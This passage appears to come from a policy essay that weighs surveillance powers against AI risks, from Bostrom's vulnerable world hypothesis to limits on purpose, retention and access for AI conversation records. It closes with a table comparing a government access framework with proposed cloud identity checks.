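Bostrom does not say that governments should build such a system. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that building one, even without using it, would give a future tyrant the means of total control. As a partial remedy, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use it, and showing officials only the information they need.

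The economist Bryan Caplan had already raised the most serious objection in 2008. He argued that a worldwide totalitarian state might never fall, because its people would have no free neighbouring countries to compare it with, and that fear of other catastrophes could help create such a state. Bostrom accepts this danger, so the disagreement is partly about which disaster is more likely, and nobody has good estimates for either. Others would rather improve defences. In "My techno-optimism" (2023), Vitalik Buterin favours technologies that protect people without watching them, such as secure software and cleaner indoor air. These technologies would help greatly against hackers and viruses, but not against the homemade nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagines.

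The hypothesis is also a poor trigger for an emergency power. Ehrlich predicted famines within a decade, so everyone could see that he was wrong, but Bostrom says only that the danger will arrive "at some point", which no number of safe years can disprove. A government would need evidence about a particular technology before acting on his argument.

Today's frontier models don't fit the easy-bomb case very well. Building such a model takes a great deal of money and a large data centre, so officials can watch the few companies that do it. That could change if a developer published the weights of a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. No company could then control who used the model or how, and a government would have much more reason to watch individuals. Monitoring laboratories well is therefore partly a way to avoid mass surveillance later.

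### The same records, used differently

China's birth planners and Matlab's researchers both kept detailed records of women and births. The Chinese planners used theirs to find women to pressure. The Matlab researchers used theirs to measure whether a service worked, and the women who visited each household had nothing they could take away from it. The two groups held similar information but differed in their aims and in what they could do to someone who refused.

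AI records can also be used either to protect people or to target them. Anthropic uncovered the 2025 spying campaign by examining how certain accounts were using Claude. The same kind of search could produce a list of people who had asked about abortion or a protest. Three kinds of rules make this misuse harder.

- A limit on purpose would stop officials from using records collected against cyberattacks for immigration, tax or political cases.
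- A limit on retention would make companies delete most conversations after a short time. Some attacks take months to discover, so companies could keep flagged accounts longer.
- A limit on access would require a judge's approval for each named person, and a log of every search that an outside inspector could read.

Such limits have to hold in an emergency. In 1943 the US Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names of Japanese Americans living in the Washington area, as Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found in 2007. The Bureau had collected the names under a promise of confidentiality, but a wartime law had suspended it. Deletion is the safest of the three rules in an emergency, because a new law can lift a restriction but cannot restore a deleted record.

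Ordinary litigation can also override retention rules. In May 2025 a judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence. The users were not parties to the case. The order to keep new conversations lasted until that September.

### The safeguard questions applied

The table compares the government's access framework with the cloud identity checks proposed in 2024.

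| Safeguard question | Access framework | Cloud identity checks |
|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence open to outside challenge? | No; the test is classified | Partly; the public could comment on the proposal |
| Is the trigger observable? | Not to outsiders | Foreign identity is; a model's possible use in attacks is less so |
| Are the means reversible and limited? | Mostly; access is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days | An account can reopen, but disclosed data cannot become private again |
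| Are quotas avoided? | Yes | Yes, though penalties could encourage too many reports |
| Is the evaluator separate? | From the company, but not from the agencies that use the models | No; providers check their own customers |
| Can those burdened appeal to an independent body? | The order creates no right to | No special appeal for customers |
| Does the power expire? | No date | No date |
| Are its use published and its errors compensated? | No | Reports go to the department; no compensation |

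The framework does badly mainly because of its secrecy, which officials could reduce without delaying any tests. The identity checks need a narrower scope more than publicity, since publishing the reports would expose the customers. They also need an appeals process that lets someone outside the provider restore an account within days, because a start-up that a provider wrongly cuts off could run out of money long before it persuaded anyone of the mistake.
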